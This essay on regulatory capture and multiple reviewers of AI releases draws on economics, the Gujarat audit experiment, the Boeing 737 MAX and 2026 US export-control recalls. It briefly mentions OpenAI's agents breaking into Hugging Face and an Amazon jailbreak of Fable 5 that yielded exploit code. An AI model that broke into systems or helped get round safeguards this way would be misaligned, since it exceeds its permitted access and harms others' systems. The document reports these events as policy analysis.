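Governments have responded to capture in opposite ways. After railway corruption scandals in the nineteenth century, France tightened central control, because the French generally trusted their central government. The United States, facing similar scandals, took discretion away from local politicians. In 1914 Congress also created a second body to enforce competition law, the Federal Trade Commission, with powers similar to the Justice Department's. The official reason was that the department had too much work, but Aubert and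 Laffont point out that a new bureau inside the department could have solved that. They suggest that competition between the two was meant to limit the discretion of each, though Congress could also control the new commission more easily.

How much a second or third reviewer helps against capture depends on the decision rule. In the earlier examples, three reviewers each approve a dangerous model with probability 0.2. Suppose the developer has won over one reviewer, who now approves everything.

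| Rule | Wrongful release, all reviewers honest | Wrongful release, one reviewer captured |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.2 | 1 |
| Any of three may release | 0.488 | 1 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.104 | 0.36 |
| All three must approve | 0.008 | 0.04 |

If a developer captures one of three reviewers, requiring two approvals is worse than relying on a single honest reviewer, because the developer needs only one more approval and has two chances to get it. Requiring all three to approve protects much better against this. But it also lets anyone who wants to stop a release, such as a competitor, block every model by capturing one reviewer. If two of three must approve, capturing one reviewer raises the chance of a wrongful block only from 0.028 to 0.19.

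A single reviewer might be harder to capture than any of the three, if the government chooses a good one and pays her well. Aubert and Laffont accept that careful selection favors centralization, but add that centralized systems have more variable results because they depend on the quality of one decision-maker.

### The formal argument for splitting a regulator

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting a regulator's job among several regulators can make capture harder, even if none of them cares about the public.

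One model starts with a company that knows something the government doesn't, such as its true costs. The government sends a regulator to find out. If the regulator discovers what the company wants to hide, the company will pay the regulator to keep quiet, and the two can share the profit. The government can prevent this by making honesty more rewarding than the bribe, but that may be expensive.

Splitting a review between two people can lower the reward needed to keep a reviewer honest. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by hiding a danger, and one reviewer has found two separate signs of it, either of which would be enough to stop the release. The developer would pay up to $100 million for her silence, so the government would have to offer her more than that to report honestly. Now suppose two reviewers have found one sign each, and neither knows what the other will do. If there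 is a 50 percent chance that the second reviewer will report, the first one's silence is worth at most $50 million to the developer, so a reward slightly above that is enough to keep her honest.

Each honest report therefore makes the other reviewer harder to corrupt, although neither reviewer takes this into account. The government gains because it can offer smaller rewards. Aubert and Laffont stress this last step because some economists have argued instead that corruption gets worse when several officials each demand a bribe without regard to the others. Aubert and Laffont think that argument overlooks the government's ability to change its rules in response.

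The result holds when the regulators propose only "safe" deals, meaning deals the company would accept whatever private information it has. Laffont and Martimort found that with such deals, the result still holds if the company's preferences or the order of events change.

It also assumes that the regulators don't collude with each other. Writing with Aubert a year later, Laffont called this assumption the major weakness of his own argument and several related ones. If the two reviewers in the example agreed to sell their silence together, the price would return to $100 million and the government would in effect face a single regulator again. Giving regulators different information makes such agreements harder, because neither knows how much the other has to sell. Asking them to supervise each other may make agreements easier, because they can trade favors.

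The AI testing institutes AISI and CAISI are only partly independent of each other. They answer to different governments, so a company or politician who influences one doesn't automatically influence the other. But they agreed to share research, access and staff, and they publish joint reports. This cooperation helps them search for dangers, though it probably makes them a weaker safeguard against capture than two institutes that worked separately. There is no sign that any company has captured either one.

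Aubert and Laffont describe another reason for separation, from work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. Suppose the government can reward an investigator only according to the decision that follows. An investigator who has found a good argument for one decision then has no reason to look for arguments on the other side, since finding one might leave the matter undecided and lose her the reward. Two investigators, each looking for one kind of evidence, will search harder. For an AI release, one team could look for dangers while another documented what hospitals or researchers would lose if the developer held the model back. This too works only if the two don't collude. Separation also makes coordination harder, and Aubert and Laffont say that whether this outweighs the benefit is an empirical question.

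### When the reviewed party chooses its reviewer

Having many reviewers offers little protection if the company under review can choose among them. Suppose a developer needs the approval of one auditor, and each auditor would independently approve a dangerous model with probability 0.2. A developer that privately consults three auditors and hires the most lenient will get a dangerous model approved 49 percent of the time. With ten auditors, it will succeed 89 percent of the time, because approval from any one of them is enough to release the model. Auditors who understand this also have a reason to become more lenient, because strict ones get less work.

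The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. The rules required every audit team to have at least two members with experience in environmental management, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports.

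Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analyzing the required samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

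- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they weren't competing for the business.
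- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with what the plants actually released.

| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment, central pay and re-checks |
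|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the auditors' readings still clustered suspiciously near the limit.

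Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at once. These firms reported higher pollution under the new system, so better auditors joining it can't be the only reason for the improvement. The incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the ordinary one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a fall of 28 percent. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose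 by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance.

The size of the average fall depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad.

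Because the experiment introduced the changes as a package, it can't show how much each one contributed. Two findings hint that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks both helped. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate if they had recently had a reading re-checked. But the researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still attract business if assignment weren't random.

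Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. This also guards against a corrupt regulator sending a friendly auditor to a favored company.

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one, since each company will hire its own auditor. The audits may not be as bad, because a large audit firm may have more to lose from a scandal than a small firm in Surat, and the audits will get far more public attention. But Gujarat also threatened dishonest auditors with losing their licenses, and this did little good while the reviewed party controlled the auditors' income. Paying auditors centrally is one possible remedy for AI too.

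Re-checking audits would be harder for AI than for pollution. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions, and a second tester can check whether a reported jailbreak works. But no existing instrument can show whether an auditor was right to call a company's safeguards "adequate". Re-checks would therefore catch an auditor who skipped tests more easily than one who had become too lenient.

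### When each reviewer relies on the others

Even honest reviewers may work less carefully because they know others are checking. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. Guards might rely on one another to keep watch, an extra guard might be working with the attackers, and an organization that felt safer might take more risks.

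The strength of the second effect, often called social shirking or social loafing, matters a great deal. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, starts from Sagan's example, in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with cases where each extra guard instead lowers every guard's remaining effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chances of stopping it are as follows.

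| Effect of each extra guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Reduces effectiveness by 15 percent | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Reduces effectiveness by 5 percent | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The first row suggests that a site should never have more than two guards, while the last suggests that adding guards does almost no harm. Bunn found the first row implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. He also noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was.

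Having more people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expects they would be more likely to fight if there were enough of them to win. Similarly, an evaluator may be more willing to criticize a powerful developer if other evaluators are doing the same. But adding people too quickly can cause problems. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that after regulators ordered tighter security, some plants had tired guards working longer hours or lowered their hiring standards. A testing institute that doubled its staff in a few months could have the same problems.

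Experiments on people checking machines give some support to the worry. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In other studies, people checked an automated system's decisions in a chemical plant less often when they had a partner, and in one of them the pair together checked about as many decisions as one person alone. A second checker added nothing in these cases, but the pairs were not clearly worse than individuals.

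Adding teams to review an AI model would do harm only if the teams shirked a lot. In the earlier example, five teams that each had a 20 percent chance of finding a jailbreak had a 67 percent chance together. If each team did half as well because it relied on the others, they would still have a 41 percent chance. Each team would have to lose more than three-quarters of its effectiveness before the five did worse than one team working properly. It could be a bigger problem if the developer tests less carefully because it expects the institutes to catch its mistakes, since the developer has the most access.

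Bunn's solution was to measure guards' performance in mock attacks designed by independent teams. The models with planted dangerous abilities, described earlier, would test AI reviewers in the same way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators normally rely on one another's work. The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed examines it in detail, while regulators elsewhere accept most of that work and check selected points. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Dozens of other countries approved the aircraft largely on the basis of the FAA's certification, so their approvals also depended on the work of Boeing's employees.

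The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important parts of the FAA did not know the details. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Regulators that relied on the FAA's work were unlikely to discover what it had missed.

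In October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency ordered new instructions for pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

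China grounded the aircraft the next day. Britain and the European Union followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for doing so. The United States grounded it on March 13, shortly after Canada, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The many regulators added little when they approved the aircraft, because they relied on the same work. They were much more useful once it was in service, because each could ground it in its own airspace without American permission. If the FAA alone had held that power, the aircraft would have flown for at least two more days, and perhaps longer, because the other groundings put pressure on the FAA to act.

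The regulators that grounded the aircraft first may have been as biased as the FAA, since Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. They also didn't need better evidence than the FAA, because an unnecessary grounding of a few weeks could be reversed and a third crash could not. Afterwards, the Europeans relied less on American findings. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, while the European regulator ran its own flight tests and waited until January 2021.

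National AI institutes could fall into the same pattern. If one country's institute tests a model first and the others accept its report to save time, five approvals would provide little more assurance than one. Separate powers to stop a model would still be useful while the developer runs it as a service, because each country could block access within its borders. They would help much less once the developer had published the weights.

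### What AI evaluators depend on

An AI developer can influence an outside evaluator without paying it, because the developer decides what the evaluator sees, how long it has and sometimes what it may publish. As the previous section described, METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Even government institutes rely on developers to let them test models.

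METR said that it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. At the time, none of METR's other published reports had needed this kind of approval. The arrangement may have been worthwhile, since the information helped METR judge the model, but readers of such a report can't tell whether the developer would have allowed a much harsher version.

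Money creates a more familiar kind of dependence. METR said in 2025 that it had accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies had given it free access and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one of the two pressures that corrupted auditors in Gujarat, but reviewers still need the companies they review to invite them back. Duflo and colleagues mention research on credit ratings that partly separates these pressures. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

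So far, little suggests that METR softens its conclusions to keep its access. It bluntly criticized weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic still gave it much deeper access for the assessments published in November 2026. Anthropic may have decided that a respected critic makes its claims more believable. But the published record includes only evaluators whom developers allowed in. If a developer quietly stopped inviting a strict evaluator, no report would appear and outsiders would probably never notice.

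Using several evaluators doesn't by itself keep them independent. A developer could give the most time and the best information to the evaluator it found easiest to deal with, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire a friendly auditor. A single government institute with a legal right to access would be harder to shut out but more exposed to political direction. Evaluators with a right of access and different funders would be safer from both pressures.

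### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which questions to ask and which documents are missing. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's safety and advisory committees on October 8. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that communications about their firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

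OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say publicly what information was involved.

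Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and OpenAI gave him no further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

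These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. A company can also enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's rules said about METR, and how the company had treated similar breaches in other departments, none of which is public. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details confidential, but outsiders can't check its account without them. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal.

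The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 10 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to 41 percent, even though the company hasn't withdrawn any formal access. Adding evaluators wouldn't help much if they all depended on the same frightened employees.

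Ignoring leaks would also harm outside review. A developer that couldn't trust its staff to protect trade secrets, or details of how to attack its systems, would have good reason to keep evaluators out. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. For that to work, employees would need to know in advance what they may tell the monitors, and the monitors would need a way to learn what the employees had to leave out.

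## The United States government as a single gatekeeper in 2026

None of the US government's testing bodies has the legal power to block an AI release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, forced Anthropic's two newest models offline three days after their launch. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. These cases are the best evidence so far of how a single public gatekeeper for AI behaves.

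### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its third section, in the text the White House issued, describes a procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
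2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
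5. Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The 30 days run until the model goes to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Since AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, a 14-day limit would probably have ruled them out.

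The procedure has gaps even if everyone cooperates. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. It also warns that attackers may target federal systems if they hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

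The clause about licenses is weaker than it seems because it limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cited a statute as its authority.

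### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already strained. Anthropic had given Mythos to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, and the administration had approved a further list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the next model came out.

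Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government the planned release date several times and that the government did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim, that the government had explicitly approved the release. No public document establishes which account is correct, though the difference matters for deciding who was responsible.

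On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according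 to Axios.

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

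The government intended the shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter and realized that it effectively meant taking the models offline, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic then tried to show that the Amazon finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. It also says that every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

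Anthropic still changed its safeguards. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much usefulness Anthropic gave up to block this one technique.

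A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA asked for more after the first fixes, and that the heads of various agencies then gradually approved the changes. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

### The government's reasons

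Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look trivial. The government has published no technical report. Its fullest on-the-record explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026).

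Anonymous officials partly answered Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who gets all the way past Fable 5's safeguards has one of the best hacking tools in the world, while someone who does the same to a weak model still has only a weak model. The government could therefore have agreed that the Amazon result was harmless and still have worried about what the next bypass would expose.

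How reasonable that worry was depends on how much finding a narrow bypass raises the chance that a broad one exists. Suppose officials initially saw a 5 percent chance that the safeguards had a serious hole, and that testers would find at least a narrow bypass within days 90 percent of the time if there was one. If testers also find a narrow bypass in sound safeguards 60 percent of the time, the Amazon report should have raised the officials' estimate only to about 7 percent. If they find one in sound safeguards just 10 percent of the time, the estimate should have risen to 32 percent.

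The evidence favors the first assumption. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow bypasses, and many security experts told reporters that every current model has them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Other experts wrote in an open letter that competing models had the same weakness. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and neither she nor the public has seen the results of the government's tests.

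CAISI's own view is unclear. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official says that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Both accounts could be true, because the strongest safeguards on the market could still be too weak for the most dangerous model on the market. But if CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, the case for an immediate global shutdown looks much weaker.

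Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order and had dismissed the risk. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that the recall would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. The complaint about the order is weak, because the order was a week old when Anthropic released Fable 5, and officials had until August 1 to create the tests and framework that developers were supposed to use.

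The case fits the earlier distinction between searching and judging. The search worked well, since one more team found a bypass that thousands of hours of testing had missed. Judging how serious the bypass was took roughly a day. The government does not seem to have given Anthropic the evidence it was relying on before the deadline, so the people who knew the safeguards best could not properly respond to that evidence.

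### Whether the government had the power

The June 12 directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the directive's legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the directive applied to all foreign nationals, and the department did not explain which military uses it had in mind.

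The department also had to treat using a model as exporting it. American rules count some transfers inside the country as exports, for example when a company shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort.

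Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Despite these doubts, the veto was effective at the time. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, and Anthropic took its models down within five hours of receiving it. A court might have overturned the directive, but by then Anthropic would probably have lost more than it could gain by fighting.

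Under this legal theory, giving someone a model's weights also fits the definition of an export much better than answering their questions does. But the rules exempt software already in wide circulation, so the government would have to act before a developer published the weights, an irreversible step.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of who gets access

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it instead announced a limited preview for a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider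 release.

| Model | What the government used | Who had access during the restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls, after release | Nobody | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export controls, after release | Nobody at first, then approved American organizations | 14 days for those organizations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | A request, before release | A small group of partners known to the government | About 12 days |

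The GPT-5.6 restriction did less damage than the Fable 5 recall because nobody had yet built anything on the model, but it is harder to evaluate because neither OpenAI nor the government named a specific danger. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic and the government at least argued in public about a particular bypass. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS quoted. He blamed people who had dismissed the risks for failing to prepare or hire experts. Khan served the president's political opponents, but the administration has published nothing that would prove him wrong.

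Accounts differ about who chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation, while RANE said the government had vetted them. The government's role is clearer for Mythos 5, since Anthropic restored access to American organizations only after the government approved it. In early July, Axios reported that nobody knew when or how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

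Choosing who gets early access is a different job from deciding whether a release is safe. A software maker that uses early access to fix a flaw protects everyone who uses its product, while a bank that uses it to protect its own systems leaves its competitors exposed. A government that wanted to protect the most people would therefore start with the makers of widely used software. It is impossible to check whether the US government did so because it has not published the partners' names or its selection criteria, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework.

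Commentators on the left and right concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says much the same. Kessler came close to confirming this view when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure.

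The threat of a recall gives companies a stronger reason to accept a review than the recall's length suggests. Nineteen days offline is shorter than a 30-day review, but a recall takes a product away from customers who already depend on it. Anthropic had also just filed to sell its shares to the public, which made an unpredictable interruption especially damaging.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

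The administration finished the framework in early August, close to the order's deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details about its contents. Another report quoted an official saying the framework was unclassified but the White House was not going to "broadcast" it to everyone.

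Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Two weeks later it received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything except a few names. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but around the start of November the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that the government has published the framework since.

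Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, none of which would obviously help anyone attack a computer. It did not ask for the government's hacking tests or the threshold, which the government has reason to keep secret. If the government published the tests, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills mattered most.

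Without the framework's text, basic questions remain open, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question directly affects AISI, because the White House had asked that autumn for American reviews to come first. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

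Protect Democracy points out that researchers trying to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. They may be repeating the government's work, or both may be leaving the same failures untested.

The American testing institute has also become less visible and less separate from the president's staff. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. Any such instruction was not absolute, because CAISI and AISI published their Kimi K3 assessment in July. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could help a small institute get attention for its findings, but it also makes it easier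 for the White House to influence a technical judgement before anyone outside sees it.

Since August, OpenAI has released its two Astra models, which it rated "Critical" for hacking. In June, an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The Astra models may have done so and passed, but the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government applied the same standard to them as to Fable 5.

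### How well the government did

The government acted quickly, and the models were offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. If an attacker had been about to use a serious bypass, a process that took weeks would have been too slow to help. But while one letter could impose the block, several agencies had to be satisfied before it ended, so lifting it took 19 days. Like any rule that requires everyone's approval, this requirement makes wrongful blocks more likely.

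The government was also able, with a single letter, to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people around the world. No testing institute could have done that. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. The government could not have used such a letter to recall GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published four days later.

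A single gatekeeper is also supposed to make it clear whom to blame, but the US government's record on this is poor. Trump directed Lutnick to act, Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent took Amazon's warning, CAISI was responsible for assessing the risk, and the NSA helped decide whether the fixes were good enough. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were clashing over who should lead, while officials with technical knowledge were leaving. Voters can still hold the president responsible for the result, but it is hard to correct a mistake without knowing whether the test was flawed, officials misread a sound test, or they made the decision before anyone had run a test.

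Representative Liccardo's office (2026) sent the Commerce Department questions within a week, including whether it had followed the consultation process that the law requires. Kessler testified to Congress a month later that there had been no review across agencies and that this kind of letter did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licenses, so the government skipped its usual review in a case that affected far more people than most licenses do.

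On the public evidence, the recall looks more like a wrongful block than a justified one. Weaker models could do what alarmed the government, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic made changes aimed mainly at one technique. Giving Anthropic the evidence and a few days to respond would probably have produced the same classifier without the shutdown. The best counterargument is that Anthropic might not have acted so quickly without the pressure, and officials say it first dismissed the problem.

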